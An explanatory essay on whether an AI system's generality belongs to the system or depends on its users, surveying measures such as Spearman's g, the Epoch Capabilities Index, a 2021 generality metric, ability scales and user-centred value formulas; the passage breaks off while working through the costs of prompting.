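# Is an AI system's generality a fixed property of the system, or relative to the people who use it?

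## What the question asks, and what a generality score can be relative to

The generality of an AI system is how wide a range of tasks it can do. Most early AI programs did one thing, such as playing draughts or reading handwritten postcodes. A present-day language model can draft a letter, repair a program or explain a tax rule when asked in ordinary words, and people call it general because of this breadth. Researchers try to score this breadth, but they disagree about what the scores describe. Some think they describe the system alone, while others think a system is general only for particular people, who bring their own tasks and ways of asking.

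Two bakery owners use the same model to help them decide whether to hire someone. The experienced user pastes in last year's accounts, gives the wage she has in mind and asks for a month-by-month forecast that includes one bad winter. She gets a table she can show her bank. The beginner asks whether he should hire someone and gets a page of advice that would fit any shop. Their needs are the same, and only their prompts (what a user gives a system to make it do a task) differ. Is the model less general for the beginner, or is it equally general but badly used?

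A similar gap appears in real use, though it is smaller than in the story. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, examined a week of conversations from February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Because these users also bring different tasks, Anthropic compared people within the same narrow task, which cut the gap to about 3 points. Further controls, including model and country, put it at about 4. Claude judged which conversations had succeeded. People who got nothing out of Claude had probably left before six months, so the gap may partly reflect who stays as well as what they learn.

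Both descriptions of the beginner fit those figures, so more figures of the same sort would not settle which is right. A piano has 88 keys however badly someone plays it. But an encyclopedia in Finnish is not much of a general reference work for someone who reads only Portuguese, and it would be odd to insist that it is one and that he is using it badly. Most of the dispute is over whether a language model is more like the piano or the encyclopedia.

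Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and capability is how difficult those tasks can be. A chess engine can beat any human at chess but can't write a shopping list, so it has great capability and almost no generality. A kitchen voice assistant that sets timers, converts ounces, spells words and finds a radio station covers a fair range of tasks, but all of them are easy. A beginner may fail to get a model to do difficult tasks, or may never think to try whole kinds of task. Anthropic's success rates don't separate these two problems, but the same report includes some data on range. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7 per cent of use among the longer-standing users and 22.2 per cent among the newer ones, which suggests that the longer-standing users used the model for a slightly wider range of tasks.

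### Four things a score can be relative to

A generality score always depends on something besides the system being scored. It can depend on the other systems in the test, the choice of tasks, the people whose results serve as a baseline, and the people who use the system.

Dependence on the other test-takers is the oldest of these, and it comes from research on people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even dissimilar ones. Marks in Classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French and at 0.63 with marks in music (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none at all). He summed up the pattern in a single statistical factor, which he called *g*, for "general". It summarises how test scores vary together across a population, so if every child in the school had identical marks, there would be nothing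 for it to summarise, however clever the children were. A person's *g* score therefore describes her standing relative to the other people in the group, rather than an amount she has on her own, like a height.

The pattern in a group can also be a poor guide to any one member of it. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues had 101 young adults do nine mental tasks on about 100 days each, and examined how each person's scores rose and fell together from day to day. The patterns differed from one person to the next, and g was much less prominent within persons than between them. But according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Spearman's idea that a real general intelligence explains the differences between people still dominates the field. If that idea is right, each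 person has a general intelligence, but g is still a statistic calculated from the scores of a group.

AI has a present-day relative of g. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale of "general capability". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles a method from school testing. Each model *m* gets a capability $C_m$, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score of the model on the benchmark is

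$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using whatever benchmark results are available for each model. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

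A score of 140 on the index therefore indicates only a model's place relative to other models. Epoch AI acknowledges that an old model's score can shift slightly when new models join the calculation, even though its own results have not changed. The index also blends generality with capability. A highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its own field, while success on hard benchmarks raises a score.

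It is easier to see that a generality score depends on the tasks. Epoch AI had to choose its 41 benchmarks, and it looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and still hard enough to tell good models apart. It left out tests that rank models by head-to-head contests, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. A group with other priorities, such as nursing and furniture repair, might well have ranked the same models differently.

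The norm group is the set of people whose test results a score is measured against. IQ testers, for example, convert raw marks so that the norm group's average is 100. Suppose a company announces that its model outscores 90 per cent of candidates in a law exam. The candidates are the norm group, whether or not they have ever used the model. If the company compared the model with practising judges instead, the figure would probably fall, even though the model and the exam stayed the same.

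A generality score can also be relative to a user population, which is a group of people described by the tasks they bring, the ways they ask and what counts as useful to them. The score can change with the users even if the rival systems and the yardstick stay the same. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of non-native English in prompts, found that responses tend to resemble the prompts in writing quality. Users with poorly organised prompts or a limited vocabulary got responses with the same weaknesses, though better language use and mechanics (roughly, grammar and spelling) went with slightly weaker responses. These results are about writing quality and don't show that a model is less general for some users, since it could write clumsily for someone across a very wide range of tasks.

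The dispute is about whether generality is relative to users, but this is often confused with whether it is relative to other systems, tasks or a norm group. A shift in index scores when a new model arrives shows that the scores depend on the other systems, not that they depend on users. A measure that needs no norm group or rival systems still depends on the prompts someone wrote, so it doesn't describe the system alone. Tasks cause the most confusion, because users bring tasks with them. If a test designer picks one list of tasks and applies it to every system, the scores are relative only to tasks. They become relative to users if the right list depends on who is using the system.

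### The duplicate test

Philosophers have a way of putting the question more sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) introduces it with mass and weight. An astronaut keeps her mass on the Moon and loses most of her weight, because weight depends on what is pulling at her. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of what else exists. A relational property is one that it has only in relation to something else, such as being someone's neighbour. (Philosophers usually prefer the word "extrinsic". Most people have longer legs than arms, which is a relation if anything is, but it holds between their own parts and no outsider comes into it.)

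A relational property can still be real and objective. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, though nothing in her had to change. Similarly, an old model's index score can move because Epoch AI has added new models, without any change to the old model. People who tie generality to users think the model in the bakery becomes less general when the beginner takes over from the practised baker, even though its weights stay the same.

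The philosopher David Lewis observed that perfect duplicates always share their intrinsic properties, while duplicates in different surroundings differ in their extrinsic ones. By this test, generality is relational if two identical copies of a system could differ in generality when different people use them. The test is unusually concrete for software, because copying a file makes a perfect duplicate, whereas perfect duplicates of people or planets exist only in thought experiments.

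Generality might be relational even if no two copies of a system ever differed in it. Suppose everyone on Earth asked for the same things in the same words. The copies would never differ in practice, but they would if their users did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being a popular man with a mass of 500 kilograms. If no man has that mass, no two duplicates in the actual world differ in whether they have this property, but it still depends on other people because popularity does.

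In "Defining 'Intrinsic'" (1998), Rae Langton and Lewis instead require that a thing could have an intrinsic property, or lack it, whether or not it was alone in the universe. Being six metres from a rhododendron fails this condition, because nothing alone in the universe could have that property. Some contrived properties pass, such as being either a cube that is alone or a non-cube that isn't, so the condition can't serve as a definition by itself. To apply it to generality, we can ask whether a model on a disk could be general in a world without users. Someone who thinks generality is intrinsic will say yes, while someone who ties it to users has to say either that the question has no answer in that world or that the model is general for users who might have existed.

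Possible users complicate the duplicate test, though. Suppose we call a model "general for accountants" if it would do the tasks accountants bring, when asked the way accountants ask. A copy in a kindergarten has that property as much as a copy in an accounting firm, because it would serve accountants if any used it. The two copies are therefore equally general for any named group, but they can differ in how general they are for the people who actually use them. Two people could accept all of this and still disagree about which of these properties should be called simply "generality".

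### What "the system" may mean

The duplicate test also requires specifying what is being copied. "The system" sometimes means the trained weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. It sometimes means the weights together with a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. It can also mean a product, with the maker's standing instructions, filters and a text box.

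People who disagree about generality may be thinking of different things, such as a model alone or a model together with its harness. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks in which a model must convince an automatic checker that a claim is true by sending messages under fixed rules. They ran ten models inside harnesses and note that a score evaluates the whole agent rather than the model itself. They looked closely at two models on the 40 tasks that take several rounds of messages, and found seven or eight cases for each in which the model had the right method but failed for other reasons. Mistakes with the message rules or the tools occurred in 44 per cent of one model's failed runs and 58 per cent of the other's. A better harness might catch some of these mistakes, and the system would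 then complete more tasks with the same weights.

Shu and colleagues also found that guidance in the prompt, from engineering instructions to knowledge about the particular problem, changed success rates substantially. When a practised user types a good instruction, the credit seems to belong to her. If a company builds the same words into its product, they are part of the system, and a beginner benefits without having to write them. Many products also keep notes on earlier conversations, so two copies that start out identical are no longer duplicates after a month with different people. A difference between them would not show whether generality is relational.

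There are four possible answers. The first is that generality belongs to the system, whose range stays the same however well people use it. The main attempt to make this precise is a generality metric from 2021, which measures how completely a system solves all tasks up to a level of difficulty. The second is that a system's generality is relative to its users. Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023) argue in *Your Prompt is My Command* that a system is not general for someone who cannot find the right command for any of its tasks. The third is that generality belongs to the person and the system together, because a tool that someone uses closely enough can become a literal part of that person's thinking. The fourth is that generality is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even in its box, and a system may likewise have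 a fixed range that different users bring out to different degrees.

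## The case that generality belongs to the system

People who hold that generality belongs to the system argue that if a score changes while the system stays the same, the score is measuring something besides the system, such as the rival models in the test or the user's skill. Similarly, if a kitchen scale gave a different reading for the same bag of flour whenever a different cook used it, we would conclude that the scale was faulty, not that the flour's weight depended on the cook.

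It is easiest to accept that a system's generality doesn't depend on others when the others are rival models. Scores calculated from a whole pool of test-takers are especially unreliable for software, because anyone can copy a program. Suppose a tester adds fifty copies of a program that solves one unusual set of hard puzzles and nothing else. In a statistic calculated from the pool, such as Spearman's *g*, solving only those puzzles can become the normal pattern, and programs with broad abilities then appear abnormal. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) raises this problem and offers a measure that a tester can calculate from one individual's results. José Hernández-Orallo, the computer scientist who led the work, later helped write *Your Prompt is My Command*, which is on the other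 side of the dispute.

When a beginner takes over from an experienced baker, the model they use stays the same. A company can train and test a model before it has any customers, and it seems odd to say that the model has no generality until they arrive. If both bakers do better with one model than with another, the obvious explanation is a difference between the models.

These arguments aren't decisive. A spring scale correctly gives an astronaut a lower reading on the Moon, because weight depends on gravity, so the kitchen-scale argument works only if generality is like mass rather than weight. Its defenders can make that plausible by producing a measure that doesn't depend on rivals or users and still captures what people mean by "general".

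### From a curve to a number

The evenness of a system's marks across tests is an unreliable measure of its generality, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show with an invented example. Two systems take six tests and both average 62.5 per cent. The first gets some marks on every test, while the second fails two of them completely, so the first looks more general. But the questions vary in difficulty, and once we take that into account, the second looks more general. It is reliable on easy questions and drops off sharply on harder ones, whereas the first is as patchy on easy questions as on hard ones because it gets everything in one subject wrong.

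On one definition, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty. The level can be low, so even a kitchen voice assistant could in principle be fully general.

To turn this into a number, we give each task a difficulty *h* and write $\psi(h)$ for the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Plotted against *h*, this usually gives a falling curve. Capability, $\Psi$, is the area under it:

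$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. The next quantity, the first moment, weights each success by its difficulty:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

Dividing *M* by $\Psi$ gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. If the system solves everything up to $\Psi$ and nothing beyond, that average is exactly half of $\Psi$, so $2M$ equals $\Psi^2$. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes at higher difficulties, which makes *M* larger. The excess gives the spread:

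$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$. A system with no gaps below its limit has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality.

Infinity is an awkward score, and the size of *S* depends on the units of difficulty, so there is also a normalised version. Let *q* be the difficulty of the hardest tasks. For a given capability, $S^2$ can run from zero to $2\Psi(q-\Psi)$. A system with the same success rate at every level lands in the middle, at $\Psi(q-\Psi)$. Normalised generality, $\gamma$, compares a system with that middle case:

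$$x = \frac{S^2 - \Psi(q-\Psi)}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}, \qquad \gamma = -\operatorname{sign}(x)\sqrt{|x|}$$

The sign has to stay outside the root because *x* is negative for any system more general than the middle case. The result runs from −1 to +1.

Here are four imaginary systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| System | What it solves | $\Psi$ | $M$ | $S$ | $1/S$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
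| A | Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| B | Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | Everything at 0, falling in a straight line to nothing at 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 2.9 | 0.35 | +0.82 |
| D | Nothing up to 5, everything beyond | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

All four have the same capability, but their generality differs as much as possible. Most real systems are probably more like C than A, since success tends to decline gradually.

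These formulas don't include the kind of task. If System B solves half the tasks, it gets the same score whether it does every sum and no spelling question or is unreliable at both. The range of tasks a system can do still affects its score, because a system that can't do a whole kind of task will miss even the easy tasks of that kind, which lowers the left end of the curve. But the score reflects range only if the test includes easy tasks of every kind. A chess engine could score as fully general on a test made entirely of chess puzzles.

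Generality also needs to be read alongside capability. By the formula alone, a brick is infinitely general, because it solves nothing, so its $\Psi$ and *M* are both zero and its spread is therefore zero.

### Mazes and letter series

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the metric on 496 people who each attempted 23 mazes. In these puzzles, called Elithorn's Perceptual Mazes, a player traces a route through a lattice to collect as many yellow dots as possible. A maze's difficulty is intrinsic, meaning it comes from features of the maze such as its size, the density of the dots and the number of steps.

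The players' mean normalised generality was 0.31. About 13 per cent scored below zero, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Some of them may have had a favourite trick, such as staying near the middle, that suited only some mazes. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

The researchers also ran a factor analysis, the kind of method behind *g*, on the same results. No single factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation, so the group had no dominant general factor. Some individual players were still very general by the new metric, which is good evidence that it measures something other than *g*.

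The second test compared 48 people with 12 programs at continuing a series of letters or filling in a gap. It measured the difficulty of each series with Levin's Kt, a measure from computer science that combines the length of a program that would produce the series with the time the program would need. A researcher can calculate Kt without anyone attempting the series. The people had a mean normalised generality of 0.45, so Kt was a reasonable guide to what they found hard.

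Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters. They had high capability, between 11 and 12 on the Kt scale, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and missed simple ones that followed another pattern. As its designers had hoped, the metric reflected this specialisation even though no one had sorted the series by type.

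Another program answered "a" every time. It was rated more general than the programs that always gave some other letter, because "a" happened to be the right answer to a few easy series. With only 35 series in the test, a few lucky answers on easy series can affect the result a lot.

The main weakness of both studies is that each covers only one kind of puzzle. A person who solves every maze up to a certain difficulty might be unable to fill in a tax form. The metric measured steadiness within mazes or within letter series, but most people mean something much wider when they call a system general. Measuring that wider range requires difficulty scales that cover both a geometry proof and a history question.

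### Eighteen scales for any task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed 18 such scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published a revised version under the same title in 2026. Hernández-Orallo is again a co-author. Eleven scales cover broad abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual a task is and how long it takes, since both can make a task harder without requiring more skill. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, because guessing can earn some credit on multiple-choice questions.

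For each scale, the researchers wrote a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three sample questions at each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the solver must say where Sally will look. Under these rubrics, the puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model, GPT-4o, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

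Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and measured each model's ability on each scale. To find how much natural science Llama-3.1-405B knows, for example, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. On the remaining 3,785 questions, a failure is less likely to come from bad arithmetic or a very long text. They plotted the model's success rate at each level and fitted a smooth falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50 per cent, which was 4.3. For curves of this shape, that level is usually the same as the area under the curve, so this definition of ability is close to $\Psi$ in the 2021 metric.

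Llama answered 62 per cent of those questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that figure to below 40 per cent. Llama's ability score would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change. The researchers describe ability as a property of the system, unlike performance, which also depends on the set of tasks.

The distinction helps explain why a model can score very differently on two tests that are both supposed to measure mathematical reasoning. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 13.3 per cent on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems. A single profile of the model fits both scores, because its quantitative ability is 4.5, while a typical GSM8K problem demands about level 2 and OlymMATH Hard has demands around 4 and even 5.

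A tougher test is whether a question's ratings can predict if a model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical forecaster for each model to make this prediction. They scored the forecasters by how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 when the training data excluded the task, and 0.75 when it excluded the whole benchmark. A language model trained on the text of the questions, which needed much more computation, matched the 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions but fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks.

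These results are the best support for the view that generality belongs to the system. If the measured abilities were a by-product of one test, they would do little to predict results on another. But the forecasts get noticeably worse as the questions become less familiar. There were also few questions above level 5, so the researchers had to extrapolate the abilities of the strongest models. Stronger models have since come out, and the scales will need harder questions to place them.

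The study also prompted the models in a fixed way. They received no standing instructions, and the prompt asked them to reason step by step unless they already did so by default. OpenAI's o1 ran with its reasoning effort set to "low", although a customer could have chosen a higher setting. The forecasts show that abilities carry over from one set of questions to another, but they can't show that abilities carry over between users, because the study didn't vary who was asking.

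An ability profile also consists of 18 measures of capability, with no single figure for generality. It can show that a model knows a lot of science and is weak at logic, but judging how general the model is overall still requires some way of combining the scales.

### Definitions without users

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines its measurements into one figure. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both "versatility" (breadth) and "proficiency" (depth), so the definition requires both generality and capability.

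Their test has ten parts, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and speed, and each counts for up to 10 per cent of the total score. The parts come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on over a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

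This definition doesn't mention users. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their test as a large collection of tasks and add that anyone can check by hand whether an AI can solve them. That is reasonable if the answer doesn't depend much on who checks. If it does, the beginner with the bakery might give GPT-5 a different score from the experienced owner, and there would be no obvious reason to prefer either score.

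The definition does rely on a norm group, well-educated adults. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of rival definitions of AGI, rates this as a strength because it looks for definitions that state precisely whom they compare machines with. The review also separates the psychological theory, which nobody designed with AI in mind, from later choices about adapting the tests and weighting the parts. Those choices affect the score. Without the part on memory storage, GPT-5 would have scored 57 out of a possible 90, or 63 per cent.

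Such a total also gives less information about range than the 2021 metric or a full ability profile, because a system could reach 57 per cent by being mediocre at everything or by being excellent at some things and useless at the rest.

European Union lawmakers also defined generality without mentioning users. Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider puts it on the market, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that are still in research or development, but it has no requirements for how many users a model must have or who they must be.

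Officials consider user numbers when they judge how dangerous a model is. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means harm on a very large scale. The list includes the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its benchmark results, its number of registered end users and its reach in the European market. Its reach counts as high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. Two identical models could therefore be equally general-purpose in law while only the more widely used one counts as a systemic risk.

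This division of labour is sensible, but it is weak evidence about what generality is. A company needs to know which rules apply before its model has any customers, so a definition that depended on the customers would be impractical even if it were correct.

### Who sets the difficulty, and who asks?

The 2021 formulas start from the curve $\psi(h)$. To draw that curve, someone has to decide how difficult each task is and how to present it to the system, and neither decision can be inferred from the system's weights.

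The choice of difficulty scale can change which system ranks as more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the measurements of their petals and sepals. They first rated a flower as difficult if many of its ten closest matches belonged to other species. On that scale, the most general program was a hybrid of two standard methods, a decision tree and naive Bayes. When they instead rated difficulty by how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, a quite different method. Both scales are intrinsic, and the programs and their answers were the same in both analyses.

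This can happen even when two scales put the tasks in the same order. For example, system X might solve every task up to difficulty 1 and half the tasks from 1 to 4, while system Y solves every task up to 5 and half from 5 to 9. Their spreads are 1.5 and 2, so X is more general. If we replace every difficulty with its square root, so that 4 becomes 2 and 9 becomes 3, the spreads become 0.5 and about 0.38, and Y is more general. The metric therefore depends on how much harder one task is than another, as well as on which is harder.

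Zhou and colleagues set these distances by reference to people. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer questions at each successive level, so roughly one person in a hundred could answer a level 3 question. They took this pattern from education statistics, extended it to all the scales, and left proper calibration to later work. As they claim, the abilities they measure don't depend on which other AI systems are in the test, but the units depend on a human norm group.

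The choice of humans also matters. One of the five knowledge scales covers what most people in a given society pick up from daily life. A question about how much money to give at a wedding in Osaka is easy for many people in Japan and hard for most people in Peru. The researchers found that cultural differences explained some of the disagreements among their five raters.

The 2021 paper also allows extrinsic difficulties, which come from the results of other agents. Its chess examples use a 2005 computer championship in Reykjavik, where the difficulty of a game is the opponent's final score. The winner, Zappa, beat every program except Fute, which drew with it and finished last. By the metric, that draw counts against Zappa's generality, because Zappa dropped half a point against the easiest opponent. If Fute had not entered, Zappa would have won every game and its spread would have been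 zero. Zappa's generality by this metric therefore depends on which other programs entered, which is the fault that the kitchen-scale argument was supposed to rule out.

This matters because each of the paper's intrinsic scales covers a single kind of task. For its mixed collections, such as a set of 45 Atari games, the researchers derived difficulty from other players' results or from a reference distribution. The studies closest to the everyday meaning of generality therefore depend most on something outside the system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a tester can take difficulties from one population and apply them to a new system. That prevents the new system and those it is compared with from changing the scale, though the units still come from the original population.

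A language model's results can also depend on who writes the prompt, whereas a maze is the same for every player. Suppose we draw one curve for the bakery model from the experienced owner's prompts and another from the beginner's. With the owner's prompts, the model solves everything up to difficulty 5. If it solves everything up to only 3 with the beginner's, he gets less capability but the same generality, since both spreads are zero. If it instead solves half the tasks at each difficulty up to 5, the spread rises from 0 to 2.5, and he gets less of both. The metric therefore separates two kinds of failure that a single success rate would combine. But it can be applied to any curve with a finite area, including one for a particular group of users, so it doesn't settle which curve is the system's own.

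Defenders of the view can reply that every measurement needs conventions. Coffee at 60 degrees Celsius is at 140 degrees Fahrenheit, but it is equally hot on either scale. Zhou and colleagues liken their scales to measurement standards in other sciences and cite an 1899 note on thermometer scales for meteorologists. Conventions can cover conditions as well as units. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so chemists state boiling points at a standard pressure, and the boiling point at that pressure is still a fact about water. In the same way, a system's generality under a stated protocol, with fixed tasks, difficulties and prompts, is a fact about the system that any two identical copies will share.

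This reply is right, but the comparison with temperature makes current AI testing look more developed than it is. Celsius and Fahrenheit always give the same answer about which of two cups is hotter, whereas the two flower scales gave different answers about which program was more general. Early thermometers had a milder version of this problem, because mercury and alcohol expand differently and their readings differed between the points where the makers had matched them. Physicists eventually defined temperature without relying on any particular liquid. The closest equivalent for difficulty is perhaps Levin's Kt, which some researchers have proposed as a universal measure. It works for letter series, but nobody knows how to calculate it for writing a condolence letter.

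The choice of prompts is harder to settle by convention. The bakery model gets one score with the experienced owner's prompts and another with the beginner's. Both scores are facts about the model, so anyone who calls one of them its generality has to give a reason for choosing it. Chemists can use one atmosphere as their standard pressure partly because most people live and work close to that pressure. If evaluators defend a standard prompt in the same way, because most people ask roughly like that, their definition of generality depends on the users.

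## The case that generality depends on the user

A standard prompt stands in for the people who will use a system, whereas Schellaert and colleagues include those people in the definition of generality. They were writing about models that take a request in ordinary language, perhaps with a photo or a recording attached, and reply in text, pictures or code. The user picks the task, words the request and decides what to do with the answer, so the range of things she can do with the model depends on her as well as on the model. They call this range "human-centred generality" and distinguish it from the generality of a system that works on its own.

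A system has human-centred generality for a person to the extent that she can use it to complete a wide range of mental tasks that are relevant to her, with the commands she would normally give, and in a way that is effective for her. A system can fail any one of these conditions. A florist, for example, has no use for a model that drafts excellent patent applications and does nothing else. A model that could plan her deliveries doesn't help her either if it does so only in response to a phrase she would never think of. And if it plans them correctly but checking the plan takes her longer than planning the route herself with a map, she gains nothing by using it.

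On this definition, the model in the bakery is less general for the beginner than for the experienced owner, even though both have the same needs.

### The formula

Schellaert and colleagues also give a formula for what a system *M* offers a user *h*:

$$V_h(M) = \sum_{t,p} P(t \mid h)\; P(p \mid t, h, M)\; v_h(M, t, p)$$

Here *t* is a task and *p* is a prompt. The first factor is the probability that the user needs the task, so something she needs every day counts for more than something she needs once a year. The second is the probability that she would use that prompt for the task. This also depends on the system, since many people type full sentences to a chatbot but two or three words into a search box. The third factor, $v_h$, is what the result is worth to her minus whatever she gives up to get it. The formula multiplies the three factors for each pair of task and prompt, then adds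 up the products to give the value she can expect on average.

Suppose there are only two kinds of prompt, careful and plain. System X is worth 0.9 with a careful prompt and 0.3 with a plain one, while system Y is worth 0.7 and 0.6. A user who prompts carefully 90 per cent of the time gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 from X and 0.69 from Y. A user who prompts carefully only 10 per cent of the time gets 0.36 from X and 0.61 from Y.

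| Share of careful prompts | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.69 |

If *c* is the share of careful prompts, X scores 0.3 + 0.6*c* on average and Y scores 0.6 + 0.1*c*, so X is better only when more than 60 per cent of prompts are careful. A benchmark that used only careful prompts would give X 0.9 and Y 0.7. Someone who mostly writes plain prompts and chose X based on that result would get the system that works worse for them.

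Someone who thinks generality belongs to the system could accept all of this. In the example, X is worth 0.9 with a careful prompt, whoever types it. The four starting figures are therefore facts about the systems, and the user only determines how much each one counts. The full formula is harder to reconcile with that view, because the value also depends on *h*. If users in Leeds and Dallas both ask for the rules of football and get the same page about soccer, only the user in Leeds gets what he wanted.

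### What an answer costs

The benefit of an answer depends on what the user would otherwise have to do. A Portuguese translation of a menu helps a baker who speaks no Portuguese more than one who grew up in Lisbon. Schellaert and colleagues also count the user's effort and risk. If the experienced baker wants a forecast, she has to work out a prompt that will produce one, fit her accounts into it, and pick the table out of the text around it. They call the last two steps wrapping and unwrapping. She then has to check the table, and if she misses a mistake, she may hire someone she can't pay. A wrong figure stated confidently adds to this risk because it discourages her from checking. She has also spent time learning what the model is good at.

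The balance of these burdens varies with the task. Schellaert and colleagues mention pictures of armchairs shaped like avocados, which are hard to make and easy to check. By contrast, a request for the dose of a prescribed drug takes seconds to type, but a mistake can be dangerous and a patient may be unable to spot it.

How well a user can check a model's response also depends on what they already know. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of common claims about AI, argues that language models are not general-purpose "in any meaningful way" because, although they respond to any prompt, it takes a lot of contextual knowledge to tell whether a response is useful. This is a good reason to think that a model's usefulness varies between people, but it doesn't show that the model is general for nobody. If an accountant can tell a sound forecast from a bad one and a beginner can't, the model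 can do more for the accountant.

### Averages over people

Schellaert and colleagues accept that differences between people are limited, and say it can still make sense to use a fixed set of tasks and prompts, or to average $V_h$ over a chosen distribution of users. They mainly want testers to state which distribution they chose.

The choice of user population can change whether X or Y has the higher average. Suppose half of all users prompt carefully 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. X then averages 0.60 and Y averages 0.65. If three quarters of users are in the first group, X averages 0.72 and Y averages 0.67. None of these averages matches what an individual user gets.

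This concession brings the 2023 definition close to the idea of a standard protocol, since both allow a tester to publish one figure for each system. But a standard protocol adopts its set of prompts as a convention, like standard pressure in chemistry, which other people can find inconvenient but not false. Under the 2023 definition, the tester claims that the prompts represent how a particular group, such as nurses in Britain, asks for things, and other people can check this by studying what those nurses ask.

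Developers make a similar choice when they build a model. Schellaert and colleagues point out that how a model interprets a request reflects whose views went into its training data and development. A model that assumes "football" means soccer favours some users' ordinary wording over others'. Tests that use only one wording of each question may not reveal this.

They want to keep tests without users, which they describe as informative and comparatively cheap, but they think such tests are not enough. Hernández-Orallo has continued to measure systems without users, and his website lists the paper on the 18 general scales among his recent highlights. The 2023 definition can therefore supplement his earlier approach, for tools that people operate by prompting, without retracting it.

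### GPT-3 in ordinary hands

Five of the researchers behind the 2023 definition had already tried to measure how much effort prompting takes. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues adopted the idea that a general system solves a range of tasks up to some difficulty, but they had volunteers write the prompts. They then compared the effort of doing a task with and without a model.

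Without the model, a person who solves *n* problems of the same kind spends some effort, *G*, on each. Her answers may also fall short of being fully useful, by an amount $L_H$. Her total cost is

$$C_H = n\,(L_H + \beta G)$$

With the model, she devises a prompt once, at a cost of *D*. For each problem, she then has to fit it into the prompt (*W*), extract the answer (*U*) and check it (*K*), and the answer may again fall short, by $L_M$:

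$$C_{H,M} = \alpha D + n\,\bigl(L_M + \gamma(W + U) + \delta K\bigr)$$

The Greek letters set how much each kind of effort counts relative to a loss of quality. In the full version, each term is an average over the problems, prompts and answers that might occur.

She spends *D* only once, so the model becomes more attractive as the task repeats. Suppose a prompt takes 60 seconds to devise and 20 seconds to use each time, while doing the job by hand takes 30 seconds. If the answers are equally good and she values every second equally, she breaks even at the sixth problem.

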